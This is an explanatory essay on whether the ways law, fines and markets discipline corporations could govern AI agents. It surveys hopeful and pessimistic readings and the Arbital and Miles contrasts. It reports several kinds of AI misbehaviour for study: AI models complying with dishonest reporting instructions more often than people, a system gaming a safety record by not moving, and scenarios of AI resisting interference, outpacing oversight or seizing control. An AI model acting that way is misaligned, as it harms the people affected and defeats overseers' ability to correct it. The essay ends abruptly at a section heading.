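# Corporations under Law, Fines and Markets as a Guide to Governing AI Agents

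## How law, regulation and markets are meant to discipline a company

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person. It can own land, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist after its founders die. Corporations run almost all large-scale business in market economies, but they sometimes cheat customers, pollute rivers and hide losses. Governments have spent more than a century developing ways to hold them accountable, through courts that award damages, agencies that write and enforce rules, and markets in which a bad reputation loses a company money.

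That record now interests lawyers and AI researchers because the corporation is the most familiar powerful actor that is not a human being. They ask whether the tools used to discipline companies could also hold AI agents to human norms. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act in the world with little supervision. They already transact, publish and operate external systems without a person approving each step, according to a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Some lawyers and researchers find the corporate record encouraging, some read it as a warning, and some reject the comparison. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how companies are supposed to be disciplined.

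### What a corporation is in law

Most legal systems recognise both natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are other entities that a state has given rights and duties. Companies are the most common juridical persons, but *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

According to *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017), business corporations have the same five features in virtually every economically important country: legal personality, limited liability, shares that their owners can sell, management under a board, and ownership by the people who put up the capital. Legal personality gives the company its own assets, so a shareholder's creditors cannot seize a machine from the company's factory. Limited liability protects the shareholders. Someone who paid $1,000 for shares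 can lose only that $1,000, even if the company collapses owing $10 million. However, as Chesterman notes, courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners liable when they have used the company for fraud or injustice.

Because shares change hands freely, the owners of a large company seldom run it, and its managers may look after their own pay or standing at the owners' expense. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one party acts for another but has somewhat different interests. Armour and colleagues read most of corporate law as a response to three such conflicts: between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, and between shareholders and the creditors, employees and others who have contracts with the company. None of the three covers the people who live downstream of the factory. A cost that falls on them is an externality,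 a cost to people who are not party to the activity that causes it, and their protection has to come mostly from outside corporate law.

### How an employee's crime becomes the company's crime

A company can act only through people, so courts need a rule for when those people's acts count as the company's. In the United States the rule is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Courts had long used it to award damages, but its use in criminal law was more contentious because an old doctrine held that a corporation could not commit a crime.

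The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909) rejected the old doctrine that a corporation cannot commit a crime. The railroad's published rate for sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers privately agreed to charge one Detroit dealer 18 cents by refunding the difference, because they feared the dealer would otherwise ship by water. The federal Elkins Act of 1903 forbade such rebates and treated an employee's act as the railroad's. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the railroad $18,000 on each, for a total of $108,000 against the railroad. The railroad's lawyers argued that fining the company took property from every stockholder and so punished the innocent for the guilty. The Court replied that corporations carried on most interstate commerce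 and should not escape punishment because of an outdated doctrine. The lawyers' objection is still a problem, though, because shareholders bear a company's fine whoever commits the offence.

The US Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* sets out today's two-part test for holding a company criminally liable for what an employee does. The employee must have acted within the scope of his or her duties, and must have intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. Neither part is hard to meet. In one case the company argued that its employee had broken the law to advance his own career, but the appeal court upheld the conviction because his promotion depended on the company doing well. The company need not have gained anything from the crime, and it is liable even if it had a written policy against the conduct or had expressly forbidden it. In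 principle, then, a company has good reason to watch what its employees do.

### Three channels of discipline

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, sort the outside pressures on a company into litigation, regulation and reputation.

Litigation compensates people after they have been harmed. If a chemical plant leaks solvent into a town's wells, the residents can sue, and a court can order the company to pay for their illness and for clean water. Litigation is also meant to prevent misconduct through the prospect of a penalty, which is called deterrence. Managers who expect to pay for a leak have a reason to repair a faulty tank before it leaks.

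Regulation applies before harm occurs, or at least without waiting for a victim to sue. An agency may ban a chemical, or impose duties that make wrongdoing easier to spot. American banks, for instance, must report transactions that they suspect involve money laundering. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) recounts how Riggs Bank received a $16 million fine and five years of criminal probation for wilfully failing to report such transactions.

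Reputation can discipline a company without officials having to act, because customers, investors and business partners trust it less once they learn what it did wrong. A food producer whose meat makes people ill can lose its supermarket contracts within a week, long before any trial. Its managers may also suffer if other firms hesitate to hire them.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Private parties may know more about their own risks than an authority does, which favours letting them choose their precautions and making them pay for mistakes. Administrative costs also often favour liability, since courts are needed only when something goes wrong. But the party at fault may be unable to pay for the harm, or may never be sued, and in either case the threat of damages is a weak deterrent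 and rules set in advance are needed. Shavell thought practice roughly follows this logic, with ordinary accidents left mainly to liability law and serious hazards to health and the environment heavily regulated.

Each channel has well-known faults, and the usual reply is that they do not all fail together. If the industry has captured its regulator, so that the agency has come to serve the companies it oversees, private plaintiffs can still sue; if the lawsuits drag on, the damage to the company's name is immediate. Shapira and Zingales describe this as the common assumption of experts and laypeople alike, and cite a 2022 survey that asked leading financial economists whether profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities. Some 47% said no and 30% said yes. (That is a question about outcomes, so it shows only that many economists think something restrains companies, and not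 that they credit the back-up effect in particular.)

The assumption depends on the faults being independent. Suppose each channel misses half of all offences. If the misses are independent, one offence in eight escapes all three. If they have a common cause, such as a secret the company keeps equally well from the courts, the agency and the newspapers, half of all offences escape, and the second and third channels add nothing.

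### The sanctions

The most common sanctions are damages paid to victims and fines paid to the state. How strongly they deter depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the payment multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished, discounted for delay.

Other sanctions threaten the business itself. A convicted company may lose the right to bid for government contracts or take part in federal health programmes, and a bank may lose its charter, the licence it needs to operate. Prosecutors hesitate to trigger these sanctions because they would also hurt employees, pensioners and customers who did nothing wrong. That worry explains much of the appeal of the deferred prosecution agreement, a settlement in which prosecutors suspend criminal charges while the company meets set conditions. The company typically accepts a statement of facts, pays a penalty and fixes its internal controls.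 If it breaks the terms, the prosecution can go ahead. Under the related non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges. Either agreement may include an independent compliance monitor, who reviews the company's controls and reports to prosecutors. The Department of Justice tells its lawyers not to impose monitors as a punishment and to weigh the benefit of a monitor against the cost to the business.

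These agreements have largely displaced trials. Lund and Sarin report 101 of them in 2015, roughly ten times as many as in 2005, while only twelve corporations were convicted after a trial between 2006 and 2019. Leniency has since become more explicit. In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first policy for corporate cases in every division except antitrust. Under the policy, a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and remedies the wrong will not be prosecuted unless there are aggravating circumstances.

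In exchange for leniency towards companies, the government wants evidence against individuals. According to its guidance to prosecutors, punishing the individuals responsible may be the best deterrent, because a company acts only through individuals. But in a study of settlements from 2001 to 2014 that Lund and Sarin cite, the legal scholar Brandon Garrett found that only 34% came with any prosecution of an individual, and most of those individuals were junior. Fewer than a third of the 414 people charged went to prison. Lund and Sarin attribute the pattern partly to the difficulty of building a case against top executives, who are at some distance from the crime itself. These figures predate the 2026 policy, and it is too early to tell whether leniency towards companies will lead to more cases against their managers.

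### When the offender cannot pay

Damages and fines can take no more than the offender owns. The economist Steven Shavell named and formalised this problem. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

An owner who can't pay for all the harm he causes may take too little care. For example, if an accident would cause $100,000 of harm, a precaution costing $4,000 in effort that cuts its probability from 10% to 2% prevents $8,000 of expected harm and is worth taking. An owner who has $100,000 and is liable for the harm will take it. An owner with only $30,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves him just $2,400 in expected liability (8% of $30,000), and he won't take it.

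The owner's decision in this example also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, he pays however careful he was, so the precaution removes only part of his 10% risk, and he takes it only if he has more than $50,000. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he was careless, so the precaution removes the entire risk, and he takes it if he has more than $40,000. Shavell proved the general result that negligence keeps injurers careful at some levels of wealth where strict liability does not, but that below a certain level neither rule does.

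Insurance does not fill the gap by itself. If the owner with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne, so he may reasonably buy none. If he does buy it and the insurer cannot see how careful he is, the policy gives him less reason to be careful.

Large firms can have this problem too. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Limited liability also lets owners create the problem deliberately by putting a hazardous business into a separate company with few assets, since anyone who sues that company can generally recover only what it owns.

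### AI agents, and why people compare them with companies

The word "agent" means different things in computer science and law, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens by quoting both definitions. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, a rational agent chooses the action that it expects to score best on its performance measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge. In the common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. AI agents are agents in the textbook's sense, but whether they can be agents in the legal sense is disputed.

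AI agents differ from earlier software partly in how much an instruction leaves open. A program that lists flights does one thing, but an AI agent told to arrange a trip may search, compare, pay, and rebook when the airline cancels, and the person who gave the instruction may see none of these steps. *AI Agents are not ready* identifies three properties of agents: open-ended scope, action on the world, and layered control, in which authority is spread over parties such as the developer, the business that deploys the system and the user.

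The comparison between companies and AI agents rests on two similarities. First, both act on goals that nobody fully chose. A large company's conduct results from pay schemes, budgets, board votes and pressure from competitors, and one school of legal theory, which Chesterman calls realist, holds that corporations develop interests of their own. Developers train an AI agent on data and feedback rather than writing its goals line by line, so its tendencies may differ from the ones they intended. Second, both can do more than one person could. A company pools the work of thousands of people, and an AI agent can work at great speed and in many copies at once. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds that AI agents also raise the agency problem, which arises whenever one party acts for another: the agent has information that the principal lacks, it has discretion, and its loyalty is uncertain.

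Governing AI agents and governing the companies that make them are different problems, though people who draw on the corporate record often confuse them. Suppose a freight firm's AI agent forges a customs document to get a shipment through on time. A lawyer would ask who should pay, and whether the prospect of paying will make the freight firm and the developer more careful. Here the corporate record is direct evidence, because the parties under pressure are companies. But there is no reliable way to connect the act to one of them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* proposes rules that would tie each action of an AI agent to a user, a lab or a cloud provider, much as banks must identify their customers.

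Law, regulation and markets may not change the behaviour of an AI agent itself, which has no career and no money to lose unless somebody gives it some. The corporate record is only an analogy for agents, and Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will carry over to systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A large enough fine gives a developer a reason to build an agent that does not forge documents, but the developer may still not know how to build one.

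## Two opposite lessons drawn from corporations

People who use companies as an analogy for AI agents have drawn opposite lessons from their history. Optimists notice that people have prospered alongside companies, even though companies are powerful and their goals only partly match other people's. Pessimists notice how often companies have harmed people and fended off the officials who tried to stop them. History offers plenty of evidence for both views. Leo Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, points out that society has long experience with companies developing new technologies that could improve lives and also cause massive harm.

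### The hopeful reading

No single writer defends every step of the hopeful reading, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Large corporations pursue goals and can do things far beyond the ability of any one person.
2. Their goals only partly match those of the people they affect.
3. They have nevertheless not destroyed or enslaved humanity, and they have produced great wealth.
4. People can therefore live, under law, with capable agents whose goals match theirs imperfectly.
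5. AI agents will be capable agents of this kind, so people can live with them under law too.

The central comparison in this reading comes from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. Grace was answering a familiar argument for expecting catastrophe from AI. According to that argument, AI systems more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, and those goals will probably be disastrous, because nobody knows how to specify what people want or train a system to want it, and because almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather power. Such systems could then take control of the future, either suddenly or by slowly accumulating resources.

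Grace rewrote the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still held. Goal-directed behaviour is as valuable in a company as in a machine. A company that cares only about revenue might do well for years and then use its influence in ways that blatantly harm society. Companies also have far more power and resources than individuals. But the rewritten argument implies that corporations will bring about the end of humanity, which hardly anyone believes. Philosophers say that an argument like this "proves too much", so some step in it must be wrong or missing.

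Defenders of the original argument can reply that companies are made of people who rein them in (an objection with its own literature), or that companies aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace answers that they must then add that limit to their argument and show that it doesn't apply to AI systems.

A fully coherent agent would judge every option by one consistent standard and take any effective opportunity to advance its goal, including opportunities nobody had thought of. Companies don't behave this way, and Grace doubts that AI systems have to. She imagines an AI that works to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting much as a human manager would, and that never looks into taking over the world because its design doesn't include that behaviour. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote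 the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Her conclusion is much more cautious than the hopeful reading. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. The gap she found in an argument for catastrophe isn't enough to show that people can live safely with AI agents.

The economist Robin Hanson offers some of that further argument. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described a workshop at which most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the big picture. Someone forced to emigrate, he wrote, would look for a country where people wanted her skills, goods were cheap, and she didn't have to fear for her life or property. She wouldn't choose one by its answers to a survey of values. He thought people should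 judge robots (his word for AI systems) the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because they will be trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like someone choosing a country to retire to, with few skills to sell and dependent on the robots respecting their property.

Companies illustrate Hanson's point well, though he did not mention them. A customer doesn't need to share a supermarket's goals to buy bread from it, as long as the supermarket can't get away with poisoning or robbing her. One commenter on the post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. The commenter argued that fair markets have only appeared where someone stopped the most powerful people from cheating, so any law shared with robots would need effective ways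 to prevent the concentration of power.

Retirement is the hard case because a pensioner can't defend herself. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that, at first glance, an AI system able to take a person's property would do so if the property's value to the system, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what the owner might produce with it. Suppose that a plot of land is worth $100,000 to the system, that its owner would produce $70,000 worth of goods on it, and that seizing it would cost $20,000. Theft then yields $80,000, more than the $70,000 from leaving the owner alone. If courts and police raise the cost of theft to $40,000, it yields $60,000 and no longer pays. But if the system becomes twice as productive, so that the land is worth $200,000 to it, the cost must rise above $130,000 to protect the owner. The law therefore has to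 become more costly to break as the system becomes more able. The post's author had expected law to fail against AI far more powerful than people, but had become somewhat less sure of this.

Hanson suggested keeping that cost high by giving people and robots the same institutions. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advised that the two should live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and should use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves and with each other. A robot that relied on the courts for protection against other robots would then have something to lose by ignoring them when the victim was human. Companies have a similar stake, since a firm that seized a rival's warehouse would still want a judge to protect its own. Even so, the powerful can sometimes follow the law among themselves but deny its protection to everyone else, as European settlers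 in the Americas did when they respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hanson added that he was not saying people had nothing to fear from robots.

In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* (February 2024), the legal scholar Paul Weitzel argues that corporate theorists have spent the last century on the alignment problem under other names. When a system fails to do what its user wants, they would speak of agency costs, the losses that an agency problem causes. When it does what the user wants but harms society, they would speak of corporate purpose, the question of whose interests a company should serve. Weitzel says AI governance won't have a century to work these questions out, so it should borrow from corporate theory. He tested the idea by applying multitiered corporate governance structures to AI systems, and he reports better control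 and performance than a single AI agent achieved. He concedes that the two fields are not identical and that the borrowed tools will need adapting.

An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), however, opens with an AI system that kept a perfect safety record by not moving at all. The system was not acting selfishly, and the article argues that the remedies corporate law developed for self-interested chief executives, such as fiduciary duties and pay incentives, address a different problem. This objection applies more to pay than to Weitzel's experiment. A bonus would not correct a system that has misunderstood its instructions, but a second system checking the first might notice that the vehicle hasn't moved.

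### The pessimistic reading

In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) promised "lessons for AI governance from corporate governance" in the subtitle. That subtitle would also fit Weitzel's paper, but O'Reilly drew his lessons mostly from the failures of corporate governance. His essay and the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell support the following reading.

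1. Society has told companies to pursue a narrow objective, profit, which leaves out much of what people value.
2. Companies pursue it at other people's expense, resist oversight and help to shape the rules that are meant to bind them.
3. The people inside companies often fail to stop this, because their own rewards depend on the same objective.
4. People can't fully specify what they value for an AI agent either, so its objective will also leave things out.
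5. A more capable agent would pursue its objective, and resist oversight, more effectively than companies have.

O'Reilly borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's idea that corporations are "slow AIs". The comparison recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible monopolises the world's resources and decides that people are in its way. O'Reilly says companies already behave a little like this, citing fossil fuel companies that deny climate change, food companies that encourage obesity and internet companies that have made addictive products.

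His main example of resistance to oversight is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors who prescribed OxyContin, and marketed the drug as non-addictive. The company was eventually penalized, but only after it had done most of the damage. This timing matters for anyone who hopes to restrain AI agents with penalties, because a penalty imposed after an epidemic has begun can't undo it.

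Executives and directors are supposed to prevent this. O'Reilly thinks they often can't, because companies pay them in stock options, which gives them the same reward as the machine they are meant to govern. He says efforts to add environmental and social goals have had limited effect for the same reason, since profit remains the overriding objective. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives an example. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because everyone who works there knows it, but its incentives don't lead it to act on that knowledge.

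Russell made the comparison more starkly in a Financial Times interview, reprinted by the NZ Herald, in which he asked readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that people had set up with the fixed objective of maximising its profit. He said the industry "has outwitted the rest of the human race" because it is a sort of superintelligent entity. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues more generally that developers normally define an objective and build a machine to achieve it, but that outside a game like Go they have very little chance of defining the objective completely and correctly. A sufficiently capable machine may also take steps in advance to make sure that nobody interferes with it. This can happen without the machine being conscious or developing goals of its own, as long as it is very competent at pursuing an objective that people specified badly.

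Neither writer concludes that governance is hopeless. They object to leaving the objective alone and relying on restraints added afterwards. Russell wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave. Such a machine has no incentive to prevent a person from switching it off, and may have a reason to allow it, since the person's decision is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwelcome. O'Reilly wants developers to train AI models to satisfy several goals at once instead of maximising one. He would also have powerful models registered, as companies are, and require regular disclosures and audits, which is very close to ordinary company regulation.

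O'Reilly adds that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that create and own them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, offers some support for this. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted structures meant to stop shareholders from steering them towards profit, but the survey argues that pressure from "superstakeholders" will probably push them towards it anyway. These are parties other than ordinary shareholders to whom the companies have given large stakes in their future profits.

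Some critics of corporations use the same likeness to dismiss worries about AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that people in Silicon Valley who fear superintelligent machines are projecting onto computers the unchecked capitalism that they don't want to examine. Alexander replied that a resemblance can't show that the fear is mere projection, since fusion power plants resemble stars and nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He thinks the likeness is real, because companies and AI systems both optimise for goals narrower than human values, and that anyone who considers companies dangerous on those grounds has no reason to be relaxed about AI. He also warned that the likeness is limited and the comparison can be taken too far.

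### How much survival proves

The hopeful reading depends on the claim that corporations have not destroyed or enslaved humanity. That is a low bar, consistent with the opioid epidemic and everything else on O'Reilly's list, so both readings can be accurate about the past. It also matters whom "humanity" includes. England's Royal African Company shipped enslaved people across the Atlantic, and the East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British Crown took over in 1858. Neither company enslaved or conquered all of humanity, but their victims would not have considered companies to be agents that people could safely live with under law.

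Russell notes that average income per person grew about tenfold worldwide between 1820 and 2010, but it is less clear how much credit companies deserve for that growth. He lists oil and gas production among the developments it required, and elsewhere he describes the same industry as having outwitted everyone. The same companies can therefore be used as evidence for both readings. Scientists, schools, governments and trade unions also contributed to the growth, and nobody can observe how those two centuries would have gone without corporations.

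Survival may also have been luck. If corporations had carried a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe in each of the past 150 years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would have been about 47%. The same annual risk over the next 150 years would make a catastrophe slightly more likely than not. With an annual risk of 5%, the chance of a clean record would have been only about one in 2,200. The record is therefore strong evidence against very large risks but weak evidence against smaller ones that would still be intolerable. Even the strong evidence should be discounted somewhat, because nobody would be left to study the record if humanity had not survived. Near misses and partial disasters are more informative because people survive to study them.

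Grace observes that society doesn't need everyone to have good values, because incentives keep most people with bad ones from doing anything too objectionable. She thinks incentives can keep a certain range of values in check, and that this range is probably narrower for more capable creatures. If she is right, the fines and lost customers that were enough to restrain companies might not restrain an AI agent with equally imperfect goals and greater abilities.

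### How much scandals prove

The evidence for the pessimistic reading has a different problem, because nobody compiles lists of companies that behaved. Newspapers cover a drug company that fights a warning label but not one that prints it. Suppose an author names 20 companies that misled their regulators. The list would look the same whether 40 companies had the opportunity and half took it, or 20,000 had it and one in a thousand did. To learn how often companies misbehave, a researcher has to choose the companies first and then find out what each one did. The list also omits companies whose deception was never discovered, which biases it in the opposite direction.

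Scandals are a poor guide to causes for the same reason. O'Reilly blames the profit objective for what Purdue did, but the drug companies that accepted their warning labels were also pursuing profit. Something else must have made the difference, such as how addictive the product was, how closely officials were watching, or how much the managers expected to lose if caught. A fair test of O'Reilly's explanation would compare companies that faced similar temptations under different rules.

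Still, a list of scandals can show what is possible. Purdue's lobbying proves that a company can weaken the warnings on its own product, however rare that may be. How much this matters depends on the harm. For ordinary frauds, the rate matters most, because a society can withstand a few and compensate the victims. If a single failure would be irreversible, as Russell fears, the worst case matters more than the average, so it makes sense to collect worst cases.

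The step from companies to more capable agents is also questionable. Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and says that money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also help. Purdue's success with regulators depended on such resources at least as much as on cleverness. An AI agent acting alone might lack them, but one working for a company would have the support of the company's money and lobbyists. The pessimists' argument is therefore stronger for AI agents that companies own and direct than for agents that have escaped everyone's control.

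### Whether corporations are a fair sample

Both readings treat corporations as typical of powerful agents that are not individual human beings, but there are other candidates, such as states. Russell uses "agent" to cover corporations and nations as well as robots and thermostats. David Runciman's book *The Handover*, discussed in *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), treats states alongside corporations and AI.

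*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the omission matters. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the right comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people. When a commenter pointed out that states and companies have different purposes, the author replied that if people on another planet had no organisation larger than a family and wanted advice about forming bigger ones, it would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations.

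No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last for ever, so including governments in the comparison does not settle the argument in the pessimists' favour. The reply leaves open whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for expecting catastrophe from AI.

Companies have built their record while governments limited what they could do. No government would let a large company keep its own nuclear arsenal, and the author thinks it plausible that some companies would have one if they could. Governments may also rein in any company that threatens to become a rival. The good behaviour that encourages the hopeful may therefore owe less to the nature of corporations than to the presence of stronger governments. An AI agent that books freight is in much the same position as a company, because a government can order the people who run it to shut it down. The comparison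 is much weaker for an AI system that could defeat or evade such an order, since modern companies have almost always had a stronger power above them.

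## The objection that corporations are made of people and AI agents are not

A company can be restrained by the people inside it as well as by governments. Somebody has to sign the false invoice or open the valve that lets solvent into the river, and that person may refuse, or may do it and later tell a reporter. An AI agent has no people inside it who could do the same. Some writers on AI safety think this difference undermines the comparison, whichever lesson is drawn from it.

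The most detailed version of their case is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human. The entry gives roughly what Grace had asked for, a reason to fear AI systems more than companies, by listing the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous and assessing which of them companies have.

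### Where a company outperforms one person

Companies far surpass individuals at work that people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. Other work is hard to divide, such as choosing moves in a board game. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team that chose its moves by online vote.

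Arbital considers corporate strategy more like Go than like aircraft design. A company is often a worse strategist than its smartest employee, and outsiders can often see a better plan than the one it is following. People devise a company's plans, so other people, including rivals and investigators, can understand them. The main exception is a company whose researchers know something that nobody else does. A superintelligence might use tactics that no human has imagined.

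Companies also do little to improve their own thinking. Almost all of a company's intelligence is in its employees' brains, which it can't redesign. Very few companies have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on, for example, whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts to reorganise how a company thinks tend to produce more bureaucracy. A superintelligence could rewrite its own algorithms and run as many cooperating copies of itself as it had computers for.

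Finally, every company has to deal with rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, and customers and suppliers it can't do without, all made up of people who think about as fast as its own staff. In a scenario on Arbital, an AI project leads its nearest competitor by only two months. If the leading system thinks and improves itself much faster than people do, two months could be enough for an overwhelming advantage.

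Some of these contrasts fit a hypothetical superintelligence much better than the AI agents that companies use now. An agent that books freight doesn't rewrite its own algorithms, and its developer has competitors with similar products. But it can already run in many copies and work faster than the people who are supposed to check it.

### Picking the best of many ideas

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of why strategy improves so little as a team grows. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds score between 80 and 120. The team asks each member for one idea and uses the best.

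| People | Average quality of the best idea | Figure Miles gives in his video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | none |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 10,000 | 177 | none |

The middle column follows from the assumptions Miles states. The figures he says aloud are lower and would fit a standard deviation of about 11. This doesn't affect his argument, because the returns diminish either way. In the middle column, going from one person to ten adds 31 points, from ten to a hundred adds 19, and from a hundred to a thousand adds 15. The best idea from all eight billion people alive would average only about 228.

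Miles thinks the model overstates how good a company's ideas are. It assumes that people's ideas are good or bad independently of one another, but colleagues have often read the same books and make the same mistakes. If half of the variation in quality were common to the whole team, the best of 1,000 ideas would average about 146. The model also assumes the team can tell which idea is best. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, that a commentator took for a mistake, and the move more or less won the game. A company playing Go would probably have rejected that move if an employee had suggested it. The judgment of the people at the top therefore limits how good a company's strategy can be.

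The model is less convincing for decisions that a company can test. An online shop can try thousands of versions of its checkout page on customers and keep whichever sells most, even if nobody in the company would have thought of it or can explain why it works. Testing gets round the limit Miles describes, but only where trials are cheap and repeatable, which rules out decisions such as mergers.

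Miles also picked StarCraft, a computer strategy game, as one that humans could still win against AI systems, but that example is out of date. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019. The limit he describes still holds for teams of people, but a company that needed to win at Go or StarCraft today would run a program instead of relying on its staff.

### Throughput and latency

Miles also compares the speed of companies and AI systems, distinguishing throughput from latency. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long a single piece of work takes. Mailing a disk full of data achieves high throughput, but the first byte takes days to arrive. A dial-up connection delivers the first byte almost at once but has very low throughput.

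Companies resemble the posted disk in that they can handle a large volume of work but can't speed up each task without limit. A bank that hires a thousand more loan officers can handle far more applications, but each application still takes at least as long as its slowest approver. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that no number of people working together could program an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded.

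According to Miles, companies are controllable in large part because they are slow enough that even governments can sometimes act in time. If an investigator learns on Monday that a company plans to destroy its records, she may have a court order by Wednesday, while the instruction is still passing between departments. An AI agent with access to the files could delete them before she finished reading the tip-off. Software could combine the throughput of a large company with reactions much faster than a human's, and no government has ever had to regulate anything like that.

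### Pressure on the people inside

Arbital's main point about discipline is that much of the pressure on companies falls on directors and managers personally. A chief executive may face prosecution or public disgrace whatever happens to the company's earnings. Even if a company gained by assassinating a rival's chief executive, the people who arranged the murder would bear the greatest legal risk and get only part of the benefit.

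Suppose bribing an inspector would earn a company $10 million, and the manager who would have to pay the bribe expects a $50,000 bonus and a 5% chance of prison. Many managers would refuse, even if the bribe were worth the risk for the shareholders. Economists usually see an agency problem like this as harmful, but here it protects the public. An AI agent told to maximise profit can't be imprisoned, so it would only have to weigh the $10 million against the company's expected fine.

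The threat to individuals is weaker in practice than Arbital's account implies, because prosecutors who settle with a company seldom charge anyone senior. A small chance of prison may still deter a manager more than a large fine deters the company, and some people refuse to break the law even when they face no risk.

The law relies on such refusals. The legal scholars O'Keefe and colleagues, quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), argue that courts developed agency law on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and answer for breaking it. Without that assumption, an employer could profit from harm its agents cause. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for.

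Some experimental evidence suggests that people refuse dishonest instructions more often than AI models do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report die rolls for them, where a higher report paid more. They gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to several AI models, then ran a similar experiment in which agents declared taxable income. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The AI models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and about 95% of the time in the die-roll task.

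Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport the rolls reduced cheating most. But the ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of each user's instructions, which is hard to do for every task an agent might receive. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. They may not hold for employees either, because the participants were playing for cents, and someone who could lose her job by refusing might be more obedient.

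In other experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that delegation also made the people giving the orders less honest. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. A manager who would never tell a clerk to falsify a record might still be willing to set a machine to favor profit over accuracy.

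### Whether AI staff could refuse too

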